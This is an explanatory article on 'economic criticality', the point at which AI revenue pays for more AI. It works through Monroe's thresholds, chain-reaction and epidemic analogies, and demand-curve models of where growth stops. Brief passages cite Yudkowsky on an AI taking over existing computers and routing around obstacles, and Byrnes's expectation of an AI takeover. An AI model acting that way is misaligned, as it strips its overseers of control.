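# Economic criticality: when AI can pay for more AI, and where that growth stops

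## What economic criticality means and where the term comes from

Economic criticality is one name for the point at which AI systems earn more from their customers than they cost to build and run, so that their earnings can pay for more chips, power and research. Below that point, the industry can grow only while someone outside it covers its losses. Above it, the industry can fund its own growth as long as there is more work that AI can do more cheaply than people.

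"Economic criticality" is not an established term. It comes from a comment that Gerald Monroe posted in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI. Economists who study the same process use terms such as feedback loops, self-sustaining acceleration and, in the extreme case, an intelligence explosion. Monroe's version is still a useful place to start because he said where the growth ends for each of his thresholds.

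### The exchange between Christiano and Monroe

Monroe was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, whose post *Self-driving car bets* (2023) reviewed several bets he had just lost. In 2016 Christiano had bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. By that date only Phoenix arguably counted. With hindsight he thought 30–40% would have been a better starting estimate than the 60% he had given. Almost three years after the deadline, he reported in the same thread that Waymo was serving eleven cities.

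He then turned to transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would have. He put the chance of such AI arriving by July 2033 at roughly 30%. He had spent ten to twenty hours looking into self-driving cars and thousands of hours thinking about AI. The AI researchers he most respected tended to think 30% was too low.

Monroe, who wrote that he had worked for several years on software for self-driving cars, thought Christiano was forecasting the wrong thing. He argued that whether a system matches human experts matters much less than whether it produces more gain than it loses. He called that condition criticality, a term from nuclear physics, and distinguished four forms of it. AGI in the last row stands for artificial general intelligence.

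| Threshold | Definition | Equilibrium condition: where growth stops | Exponential, according to Monroe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment criticality | AI news and results attract more new investment in a period than the industry spends in it | Investors worldwide run out of money, with trillions of dollars in AI and revenue rising steadily; or they decide that the revenue gains do not justify the outlay, and a crash like that of 2000 follows | He does not say |
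| Economic criticality | AI systems earn more in a period than all their costs, including research, hardware, liability and compliance | No task remains that AI does more cheaply than a person | No |
| Physical criticality | AI-run machines do most, but not all, of the work of making the inputs to more AI and more machines | Everyone able and willing to work is already doing the tasks that machines cannot do | Yes |
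| AGI criticality | AI-run machines can learn every task needed to make more of themselves, at a net gain | The usable elements in the solar system run out | Yes |

Monroe illustrated physical criticality with an example in which people must still perform 5% of the tasks in making hardware and robots. Growth continues until the whole available workforce is performing that 5%. If the tasks stay in fixed proportion and take equal labour, production stops growing at twenty times what the same workforce could produce unaided.

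AGI criticality removes the limit on growth, and Monroe set a surprisingly low threshold for it. The machines can drop parts, ruin batches of material and fall well short of the best human experts, as long as they produce more machinery than they use up. They do need clear feedback. A newly installed solar panel either delivers power or doesn't, while a lawyer who argues one jury case every six months learns little from winning or losing. Another commenter disputed this contrast, arguing that case records, mock trials and simulated juries could all supply feedback on legal work, and that testing a new chip design is slow too. The disagreement also matters for economic criticality, because Monroe expected AI companies without capable robots to saturate once they could not cheaply replace any more experts, or once the law protected the remaining experts.

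Economic criticality is the only threshold he explicitly exempted from exponential growth. He reasoned that the marginal value of AI services, meaning what one more unit of AI work is worth to its buyer, falls with scale. The most valuable uses come first, so each round of expansion earns less than the one before. His only evidence was the $30 a month that Microsoft charged for its Copilot assistant, and he gave no derivation.

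The distinction still has some merit, because an AI company's growth depends on what buyers will pay, while a machine that builds a second machine doesn't need a customer for it. But the contrast is clearest for AGI criticality. If people still do 5% of the work, someone has to pay them, so the value of what the machines produce matters again.

Christiano also expected transformative systems to be weaker than human experts in some respects and stronger, faster or cheaper in others, but his threshold concerned the size of the economic effect. He asked whether Monroe found 30% too high or too low. Monroe first replied that once a process is critical, its outcome is certain, which left at least one reader unsure which way he leaned. When pressed for a number, he gave 90% for criticality by July 2033. He left the other 10% for the chance that investors would lose patience or that revenue from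 AI services would stop growing. He thought the industry had already reached investment criticality.

The two forecasts concern different events, so the threefold gap between them is not a direct disagreement. Christiano forecast a level of impact, while Monroe forecast a growth condition and did not say which row of the table his 90% referred to. Monroe doubted that AGI criticality would arrive before 2033 but thought one of the lesser forms might. If economic criticality is enough to fulfill his forecast, he gave a 90% chance that AI services will be profitable overall, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will provide cheap substitutes for every kind of expert.

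One reader answered that criticality seems sufficient for transformative AI but not necessary, so an estimate that counts only critical scenarios is too low. The reader is right that criticality is not necessary, since governments or investors could pay for a transformation that never covers its costs. But it is doubtful that economic criticality in particular is sufficient, because Monroe's equilibrium condition allows an industry to become profitable, fill a few niches and stop growing. Monroe made much the same point against Christiano, warning that a business selling cheap expert services could exhaust its market.

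### Thresholds and the shape of growth

Criticality is measured by the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of units in the next round that each unit in this round produces. A process grows when k is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Suppose that 100 servers earn enough in a year to keep 110 running the next year. Then k is 1.1, and if it stays there, there will be 121 servers after two years and about 259 after ten. If k were 0.9 instead, there would be 81 servers after two years and about 35 after ten.

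The value of k may not stay constant. If each new batch of servers does less valuable work than the last, k might fall from 1.1 to 1.05 and on towards 1. The fleet would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year, until k reached 1 and growth stopped. This slowdown is called saturation. Evidence that k is above 1 now would therefore show that AI has crossed the threshold, but predicting exponential growth from there requires separate evidence that k will hold steady.

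Economists use elasticities to describe the shape of growth. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other inputs fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. They ask by what percentage the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The same measure works for anything that accumulates. In the table below, a stock of 100 units adds 10 units a year, and the columns show what happens once it has grown to 200.

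| Elasticity of yearly additions to the size of the stock | Yearly addition at 200 units | Growth rate at 200 units (10% at 100 units) | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% | Sub-exponential: the percentage rate falls |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | Exponential: the rate stays constant |
| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% | Super-exponential: the rate rises |

Cunningham and colleagues call the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1, a knife-edge. Growth gradually fizzles out if the elasticity is slightly below 1 and speeds up if it is slightly above, so exactly exponential growth requires a coincidence or some mechanism that holds the elasticity at 1. This is a problem for Monroe's table, in which "exponential" is the ordinary outcome for physical and AGI criticality. It fits better with his exception for economic criticality, since a falling marginal value would tend to push the elasticity below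 1.

The economists' own threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI capability rises as capability itself rises, while outside inputs such as human labour stay fixed. They chose this phrase because the more familiar "recursive self-improvement" had taken on too many meanings. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do and employs two of the paper's authors, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for super-exponential growth or for improvement without human involvement. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a more extreme case, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

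Self-sustaining acceleration is different from economic criticality, although both have a threshold at 1. A fleet of servers with a k of 1.1 every year is past Monroe's threshold and grows exponentially for as long as that lasts, but its growth rate never rises, so it isn't accelerating. Conversely, a laboratory whose AI systems speed up its research more with each generation could be accelerating while it loses money every quarter.

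The concept closest to Monroe's idea in the economists' models is what they call an economic feedback loop. More capable AI raises output, higher output finances more computing power and data, and these raise capability again. Output here can mean a country's gross domestic product or the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop already operates at the company level, because a growing firm can afford more chips without changing their price much.

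This does not show that AI pays for itself, because a loop can operate in a company whose revenue covers half its costs, as long as higher revenue leads to more spending on chips. The formal version of the model assumes that link, with 1% more output bringing 1% more investment in computing power and data. The resulting condition for acceleration depends only on elasticities, not on whether revenue exceeds cost, which is the first requirement in Monroe's definition.

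The term "criticality" has also appeared in formal research, for a feedback loop that doesn't involve money. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research. This number is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, divided by how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

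Burtsev concludes from this that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of criticality. Enough researchers and computing power can produce fast progress even with the reproduction number below 1, and a system just above 1 may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. Similarly, AI revenue could double every year because investors are paying for the expansion, so the doubling alone would not show that the industry can expand without their money.

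### Break-even, one more unit, and reproduction

Monroe's 2023 definition of economic criticality combines conditions that a business can meet separately. He defines the threshold by comparing total revenue with total costs. He says growth stops when AI can no longer do the next task more cheaply than a person. The word "criticality" also implies that the system makes more of itself.

A company breaks even over some period when its total revenue equals its total cost. Company accounts show whether this happened, but headlines often give a run rate instead, which is current revenue scaled up to a year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion even if it booked only $6 billion over the past twelve months, and neither figure includes its costs.

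Whether selling one more unit of AI work is profitable depends on its marginal value, which is what that unit is worth to the buyer, and its marginal cost, which is what it costs to supply. No buyer willingly pays more than the work is worth, so once marginal value falls below marginal cost, further expansion loses money even if the average sale is profitable.

A business meets the reproduction condition when its reinvested earnings buy more capacity than wears out in the same period. This means that k, counted in servers, is above 1 without outside money.

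A hypothetical company has 100 servers. Each costs $1 million and lasts five years, so the company spends $20 million a year replacing the 20 that wear out. Electricity, maintenance and staff cost $0.5 million a year per server, or $50 million in total. Research and compliance cost another $10 million a year, however many servers the company runs. Its costs add up to $80 million a year, which is exactly what customers pay, so it breaks even.

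The company would lose $0.2 million a year by adding another server. Its 100 servers bring in an average of $0.8 million each a year, but the customers with the most valuable work already have what they need, so a 101st server would bring in only $0.5 million. It would cost $0.5 million a year to run and another $0.2 million in wear.

After running costs, research and compliance, the company has $20 million left, which buys 20 servers, exactly as many as wear out. So k is 1, and the fleet stays at 100. If the price of a server rises to $1.25 million, the same money buys only 16, so the fleet shrinks to 96 and k is 0.96. The company's accounts would still show break-even for a while if they based depreciation on the old servers' original price.

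Now suppose that existing customers pay $2 million more. The company then earns more than its total costs and passes Monroe's test for economic criticality, even though the 101st server still loses money. If servers cost $1 million again, the fleet can grow to 102 in the first year, but only if the owners spend the extra $2 million on servers instead of paying it out to themselves.

Cheaper hardware separates the conditions in a different way. If revenue is again $80 million but the price of a server falls to $0.8 million, the $20 million now buys 25 servers, the fleet grows to 105 in a year, and k is 1.05. Each added server brings in $0.5 million and costs $0.5 million to run, which leaves nothing for further purchases, so the company keeps buying 25 a year. At 125 servers, 25 wear out each year and growth stops. The company has reproduced for a time and then saturated, even though the revenue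 from an extra server never fell below $0.5 million. The owners would also have done better to stop at 100 servers, since each one after that costs $0.66 million a year, including wear, and brings in only $0.5 million.

A company can also fail all of these tests and still grow quickly if investors make up the difference. Monroe called this investment criticality, and it lasts as long as investors expect the company to meet the other conditions eventually.

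## What chain reactions and epidemics show about thresholds

Monroe defended his thresholds by comparing AI to nuclear weapons and Covid-19. He wrote that a nuclear weapon that has gone critical is certain to explode, and that Covid-19, once its growth was clearly exponential, was certain to keep spreading until about 44% of humanity had caught it. He thought AI would be just as predictable once it passed its own threshold. The mathematics of chain reactions and epidemics is well understood, so we can check how much a forecaster can predict from knowing that a threshold has been passed.

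### The first chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more atoms. Here k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Physicists prefer "critical" for a k of exactly 1 and "supercritical" for anything higher, but Monroe, like many people, used "critical" for both.

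Enrico Fermi's team first pushed k above 1 on 2 December 1942, with a pile of graphite bricks and uranium lumps under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. A larger pile has a higher k, because a neutron meets more uranium before it reaches the edge. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the project's own report, lists the neutron intensity at the centre as the pile grew. The intensity rose almost 300-fold while the pile was still below the threshold, from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54.

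The pile could do this because uranium also releases a few neutrons spontaneously. Below the threshold, each starts a chain that dies out, but the chains get longer as k approaches 1. At a k of 0.9, one spontaneous neutron leads to ten neutrons in total, and at 0.99 it leads to 100. The same arithmetic applies to a company whose earnings replace only 90 of every 100 servers, while investors pay for another ten servers a year. Its fleet settles at 100. If k rises to 0.99, the same outside money supports 1,000 servers, so an industry can grow tenfold while still depending on outside money.

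Fermi predicted the pile's critical size before reaching it. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the intensity, a number that should fall to zero at the critical size, and the trend pointed to about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th. Predictions from separate tests of the materials had been less accurate. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates.

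After the team pulled out the last strip of neutron-absorbing cadmium, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. This is very slow for a nuclear reaction. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning that they leave the atom as it splits, but about 0.6% are "delayed" and come from the fragments seconds or minutes later. Prompt neutrons alone would have given the pile a k of only 0.9946, so it could not grow without the delayed ones and had to wait for them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calculated that a pile with a k of 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second. (He gave the real pile's doubling time as two minutes, where Fermi's report has one.)

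So k gives the growth per round, and the length of a round determines the speed. A world economy that grows by 3% a year has a yearly k of 1.03, which is much further above 1 than Fermi's pile was, yet it takes 23 years to double. For a company that buys servers out of its earnings, a round runs from the customer's payment to the day the new server starts earning, including any wait for chips, buildings and electricity. At a k of 1.1, doubling takes just over seven rounds, which is just over seven years if each round takes a year and less than two years if each takes three months. Delay matters in AI research too, because a better system can't improve its successor until the experiments and training runs are finished.

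### From neutrons to intelligence

Alan Turing (1950) applied the comparison to machines long before anyone applied it to AI revenue. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a few are supercritical and may develop a whole theory from it. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he described the comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

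Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used k for the return on reinvested cognition. This is how much extra intelligence an AI system has for the next round after using its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He described three possibilities.

When k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". If each step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, an effort of w returns only log(w). An effort of 1,000 units then returns 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). Adding those to the original effort raises the next return to just 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

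A k slightly above 1 leads to an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up a world economy that already reinvests what it produces. An "intelligence explosion" requires a prompt k well above 1. In an explosion, the system rewrites its own software or takes over existing computers, so it can start the next round without waiting for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he admitted that his three cases combine several independent questions into one scale. His k also differs from the k of economic criticality because it measures gains in intelligence rather than earnings. The distinction between prompt and delayed returns is easier to apply to economic criticality, since it concerns timing and applies to anything that reinvests. An AI company that needs new data centres has delayed returns.

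In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out a different way to misuse the comparison, because people easily confuse two abrupt changes. The first occurs in a single pile, which does little as material accumulates and then reacts faster than its builders can add to it. Yudkowsky's comparison concerns this change. The second is the historical jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, while the best one in 1945 was 4,500 times as potent as TNT.

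Grace argued that critical mass explains very little of the historical jump. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, and nuclear ones are stronger because they draw on a far larger source of energy. She considered whether the need for a critical mass had prevented a series of weaker nuclear weapons. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, so at most seven years of gradual progress could have been skipped. Even if explosives had improved gradually over those seven years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

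Her argument also applies to AI revenue. A threshold can explain why growth starts suddenly, but the final size of that growth depends on how much there is to consume. For economic criticality, that is the stock of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people.

### Does crossing the threshold settle the outcome?

Monroe thought that once AI reaches critical mass, it is certain to spread across a large variety of tasks. He compared this to a prompt critical weapon, in which prompt neutrons are enough to keep the reaction growing.

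Operators deliberately make some research reactors prompt critical, and the reactors then recover. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Reactor Physics Pulsing* (2026), operators of a TRIGA, a widely used type of research reactor, start a pulse by raising k sharply. The power surges and heats the fuel, the heat lowers k, and the power falls again. UT Austin, which runs a TRIGA, notes that the reactor suppresses rapid surges automatically, without needing mechanical control. Fermi's pile, by contrast, stopped because an automatic device released the safety rods when its output reached about half a watt.

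Even a bomb needs careful design to keep its reaction going, because the energy the reaction releases pushes the core apart. If this happens too early, most of the fuel never reacts.

Monroe needs "critical" to mean two different things. To be certain of the outcome, he needs it to mean that k will stay above 1 until the process has run its course, which nobody can observe in advance. He also expected early growth data to show that AI had crossed the threshold, and for that he needs it to mean that k is above 1 now, which people can measure but which doesn't make the outcome certain. If he replied that a process which stops early was never critical, he would be using the first meaning, and early growth data could not show that AI had crossed the threshold.

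### Covid and the 44% figure

Epidemics seem to offer better support, because in a simple model the threshold number does determine an epidemic's final size. Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. R0 is the value of k in the first few rounds.

Suppose that people mix at random, that infection gives permanent immunity, and that nobody changes their behaviour. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. Each of those people exposes R0 others on average, so over the whole epidemic an average person is exposed R0 × z times. If exposures fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 × z). The people who escape are also the share 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

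z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

New infections peak earlier, at the herd immunity threshold, when a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, because each infected person then infects just one other. The epidemic overshoots this threshold because many people are still infectious at the peak.

| R0 | Share immune when infections peak | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No large epidemic | Close to 0 |
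| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.32 | 24% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 89% |

Monroe wrote that the final figure of 44% could be estimated from R0. In this model, a final share of 44% requires an R0 of about 1.32. Published estimates for the original virus are much higher. *Estimates of global SARS-CoV-2 infection exposure, infection morbidity, and infection mortality rates* puts the herd immunity threshold at 60–70%, which in the model corresponds to an R0 of 2.5 to 3.3 and a final share of 89–96%. A forecaster who trusted the equation in January 2020 would have predicted about twice Monroe's figure.

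The 44% is close to a real estimate. In *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) calculated that 43.9% of the world's population had caught the virus at least once by 14 November 2021, with an uncertainty range of 39.9% to 46.9%. The pandemic had not ended by then; that was only the last day their estimates covered, just before the Omicron wave. Between April 2020 and October 2021, the world had 3 million to 17 million new infections a day.

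Barber and colleagues' data also differ from the simple model in ways that matter for AI. More than 70% of the population had caught the virus in 40 countries and territories, and less than 20% in 39 others. The totals included about 400 million reinfections, which cannot happen in the model. Vaccines also gave people immunity without infection. The researchers found no clear herd immunity threshold. Even where 80% of people had some immunity, the spread did not drop abruptly.

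Behaviour and policy changed the course of the pandemic as well. On the earlier paper's estimates, about 42% of people in the Americas had caught the virus by the end of 2020, but only 0.7% in the Western Pacific, which includes China, where the outbreak began. Differences in behaviour and policy probably explain much of this gap. Monroe could fairly answer that suppression only postponed many of the infections, and he was right that the early growth was a warning of a very large pandemic. But that growth did not determine how many people would catch the virus by any given date, or the level at which the spread would stop.

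### Early growth and distant ceilings

The logistic curve is a simple model of growth towards a ceiling. Growth is almost exponential at first, and its percentage rate falls in proportion to how close the process is to the ceiling. If N is the current size, M is the ceiling and r is the initial percentage growth rate, the current rate is r × (1 − N/M), so it has halved by the time N reaches half of M.

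In the table below, four industries start with 100 servers each. With no ceiling, the fleet would grow by 50% a year.

| Ceiling | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 servers | 330 | 712 | 3,681 | 9,711 |
| 100,000 servers | 337 | 754 | 5,457 | 76,898 |
| 1,000,000 servers | 337 | 759 | 5,734 | 249,564 |
| None | 338 | 759 | 5,767 | 332,526 |

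After three years, the largest fleet is only about 2% bigger than the smallest. Real revenue figures fluctuate too much for an analyst to find the ceiling from a difference that small. After twenty years, the industry with no ceiling is 34 times the size of the one with the lowest ceiling. In that industry, k falls from 1.49 in the first year to 1.27 in the eleventh and 1.01 in the twenty-first, so the industry has almost stopped growing even though k is still above the threshold.

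A logistic curve is harder to forecast than a simple epidemic, where R0 sets both the early growth and the final size. The curve's growth rate r and ceiling M are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. AI revenue looks more like the logistic curve, because we can't tell from the profit on today's most valuable tasks how many other tasks AI could do at a profit. Real industries needn't follow a logistic curve, and the ceiling may move if AI systems become cheaper or learn new work.

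### Where AI differs

In uranium, k depends on the amount of material, its arrangement and its temperature. For an AI company, k depends partly on prices, investment and policy, all of which respond to growth. A rush to build data centres can raise the price of chips and electricity, so the same earnings buy less capacity. More competition can lower what customers pay. Large orders can make hardware cheaper in the long run. Governments may also restrict AI or subsidise it.

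Yudkowsky noticed part of this difference. The bricks in a nuclear pile won't push out a cadmium rod, but a rational agent will look for a way around an obstacle. He was talking about AI systems, but companies also look for new customers when old markets fill up, and they lobby against laws that limit them. Their rivals, suppliers and regulators respond too, often in ways that work against them.

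The pandemic is the closer comparison, because people changed their behaviour when they saw infections rising. With AI, even a forecast can change k. If investors become convinced the industry has passed the threshold, they may pay for so much new capacity that the price of AI work falls and k drops back below 1.

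## How marginal value and marginal cost set a stopping point

When suppliers add capacity faster than buyers find valuable work for it, the price of AI work falls until nobody gains by adding more. We can locate that point in a single market using only ordinary supply and demand, which also lets us check Monroe's claim that growth under economic criticality can't be exponential.

### Which tasks go to AI

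Monroe's equilibrium is the point where no remaining task would be cheaper to hand over to AI. To look for it, a firm could rank its tasks by how much AI saves on each. The costs below are invented, and the AI column includes the wages of the people who check the AI's work and fix its mistakes.

| Task | Cost with a person | Cost with AI | AI cost as a share of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 100 customer emails | $40 | $2 | 5% |
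| Translating a manual | $200 | $20 | 10% |
| Writing software tests | $120 | $30 | 25% |
| Reviewing a contract | $300 | $240 | 80% |
| Negotiating with a supplier | $150 | $400 | 267% |

The firm gives the first four tasks to AI and keeps its negotiator. If a chip shortage doubled every figure in the AI column, the firm would give contract review back to people. If the AI figures fell by two-thirds, negotiation by AI would cost $133, and the firm would use AI for that too. But cheaper chips alone may not lower costs that far. If $200 of the $240 for contract review pays a lawyer to check the result, the task would still cost $200 even if computing were free.

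Monroe's condition leaves out work that nobody does today. Suppose a factory owner would pay $30 for a nightly report on every machine in the building. A person would charge $500 for it and an AI service would charge $50. The owner buys from neither, so growth can stop while AI is still cheaper than a person. If the AI service's price later falls to $20, the owner buys the report and the market grows without replacing anyone. The most a buyer will pay for a unit of AI work is therefore the lower of what the work is worth to them and what a person would charge for it.

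Wages and the price of computing power also change as AI spreads. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work after AGI, argues that even if machines could do every task more productively than people, they would not necessarily do every task once prices had adjusted. Suppose a server costs $5 an hour to run and could translate a document in an hour, while a translator charges $25 for the job. If other customers will pay $40 for an hour of the server's time, its owner sells the hour to them and the translator gets the job.

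Wages can adjust too. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy where computing power can do all valuable work. In the long run, wages there converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is what that computing power could earn elsewhere. As computing gets cheaper, people may keep some tasks by accepting lower pay. A task list based on today's wages and prices therefore gives the right stopping point only while AI use is too small to change either.

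### A demand curve with a stopping point

Ranking every possible unit of AI work by the most that a buyer would pay for it gives a demand curve. Take this one:

P = 100/√Q

Here Q is the number of units sold and P is the price at which the last one sells. The first unit is worth 100, the 25th is worth 20 and the 100th is worth 10. Suppose each unit costs 10 to supply, including wear on the hardware.

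If many suppliers compete, any of them can profit from one more sale as long as the price is above 10. They stop expanding when the price, 100/√Q, falls to 10, which happens at Q = 100.

A single supplier that charges everyone the same price stops much earlier, because it has to lower the price for all its customers to win one more. Its revenue is P × Q, or 100√Q. At 25 units the price is 20 and revenue is 500. To sell a 26th unit, the supplier has to cut the price to 19.61, which raises revenue to only 509.90. The extra 9.90 doesn't cover the cost of 10. (With calculus, one more unit adds 50/√Q to revenue, which equals 10 when Q = 25.)

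| Suppliers | Unit cost | Quantity | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, competing | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 25 | 20 | 500 | 250 |
| Many, competing | 5 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0 |
| One | 5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |

Monroe's equilibrium condition resembles the stopping point in a competitive market, where suppliers have run out of work that is worth its cost. A monopolist stops while plenty of work is still worth its cost, so an AI company that has stopped growing may still have useful tasks left.

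The demand curve also gives the multiplication factor, k. If competing suppliers start with one unit and spend all their revenue on units for the next round, each unit sold at price P pays for P/10 new ones, so k is the price divided by the unit cost. The first unit sells for 100 and pays for ten. Those ten sell for about 32 each and pay for about 32 units, and the quantity then rises to 56, 75, 87 and 93 in later rounds. Growth slows, as Monroe expected, because k falls from 10 to 3.2, 1.8, 1.3, 1.15 and 1.07, and approaches 1 as the quantity approaches 100.

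Suppose research costs another 200 a round, however many units the industry sells. The single supplier can pay for it out of its profit of 250. The competing suppliers together can pay for it only while they sell between about 8 and 52 units. Below 8 they earn too little, and above 52 competition has pushed the price too low. Monroe counted research among the costs, so this industry would achieve economic criticality at about 8 units and lose it when it grew past about 52.

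### When costs keep falling

If the unit cost halves from 10 to 5, the competitive stopping point moves from 100 units to 400. Revenue doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 because the last unit is worth half as much but there are four times as many units.

How far the stopping point moves depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε. This is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. On the curve above, ε is 2, which is why halving the price quadruples the quantity. If ε is constant, quantity is proportional to P^(−ε). Suppose that competition keeps the price equal to the unit cost, and that this cost falls at a rate g. Then:

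growth rate of quantity = εg

growth rate of revenue = εg − g = (ε − 1)g

The second line follows from the first because revenue is price times quantity and price falls at rate g. In the table, g is a continuous rate of 10% a year.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Growth of quantity per year | Growth of revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | −5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 5% |
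| 2 | 20% | 10% |

Falling marginal value therefore rules out exponential growth only if costs and capabilities stay fixed. In the reinvestment example, k fell towards 1 because the unit cost stayed at 10. If the cost instead drops by 10% every round, k settles at about 1.23. Marginal value still falls by 10% a round, but the quantity grows by 23% and revenue by 11%, without outside money, for as long as the cost keeps dropping.

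In the *Self-driving car bets* thread, Monroe listed cheaper hardware, along with AI services good enough to sell at scale, among the things the industry needed to reach economic criticality. But he didn't say what would happen if hardware kept getting cheaper after that.

Revenue stops growing when elasticity is exactly 1. Each time the cost of AI halves, buyers get twice as much work for the same total spending. At an elasticity below 1, revenue shrinks as the cost falls, even though AI does more work.

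The extreme case is an elasticity of zero. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an imaginary economy in which machines do all the work and their owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each. Total demand is 200 units. The machines could make 10,000, but most of that capacity stands idle because the displaced workers have no income and the owners want nothing more. Cutting costs would not increase sales.

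In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht criticises a similar scenario in which AI causes layoffs, layoffs reduce spending, and the spiral has no natural brake. He answers that prices are the brake, because more supply lowers prices and people buy more when prices fall. This is true whenever the elasticity is above zero, but that isn't enough for AI companies to finance their own expansion, because their revenue rises as prices fall only if the elasticity is above 1.

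Better models can keep revenue growing even when lower costs can't. Suppose improving capabilities raise what buyers would pay for every unit at a rate a. Revenue then grows at ε(a + g) − g. With an elasticity of 1, this equals a, so all the revenue growth comes from better models.

This growth can't continue forever at a constant elasticity above 1. If AI revenue starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it would equal the whole economy after about 20 years. Well before then, either the elasticity has to fall towards 1 or the economy has to grow much faster, which depends on how quickly it accumulates capital.

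### The Copilot argument

Monroe took Microsoft's price of $30 a month for Copilot as evidence that marginal value falls with scale, because he thought the assistant obviously saved the average office worker far more than $30 worth of labour. If he was right about the savings, buyers were keeping a surplus, but a surplus doesn't show that marginal value falls.

Suppose Copilot saved employers $300 a month for each of a million office workers. The last subscription would be worth as much as the first. If several companies could supply a similar tool for $25 a month, competition would push the price down towards $25, and employers would keep a surplus of up to $275 per worker. The gap between price and value would be larger than the one Monroe noticed, even though marginal value hadn't fallen.

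In the opposite case, a monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that, from $300 for the first customer to $30 for the last. Buyers would keep no surplus, even though marginal value had fallen by 90%.

A company that charges everyone the same price will usually leave buyers some surplus, even if it has no competitors. On the demand curve above, the single supplier charges 20 for units that are worth 40 on average. Employers may also doubt that the savings are real, or find that scattered savings of ten minutes don't reduce the wage bill. Any of these could explain a $30 price.

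To find out whether marginal value fell as more people subscribed, Monroe would have needed to know, for example, whether later subscribers used Copilot less than early ones, or how far Microsoft had to cut its price to win them. He may well have been right that customers adopt AI for its most valuable uses first, but a single Copilot price on one date doesn't support the claim.

He confused average and marginal value in the other direction when he wrote about self-driving taxis. He argued that if a robotaxi brought in more than it cost, Waymo would raise as many billions as it needed and expand into every city in the United States and Europe at once. But a taxi that makes money in Phoenix might lose money in a smaller or snowier city.

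### Byrnes's trilemma

The demand curve above stays fixed while suppliers move along it. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that AGI would keep pushing both supply and demand outwards, so the market would never settle. By AGI he means chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and doing research. He asks what would happen to the price of the hardware and electricity.

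He starts from two standard principles of economics. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls in the long run. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that its price will stay high, while the second implies that it will become low.

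Byrnes concludes that both processes would continue. At a high price, manufacturers could make large profits by producing more AGI. At a low price, AGI could make large profits by finding new things to do. At a price in between, both would happen. He expects the result to be growth of far more than 100% a year, which conflicts with a third principle, that growth on that scale is absurd. He thinks economists have to give up at least one of the three. (He assumed free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, though he called these assumptions highly dubious and actually expects a takeover.)

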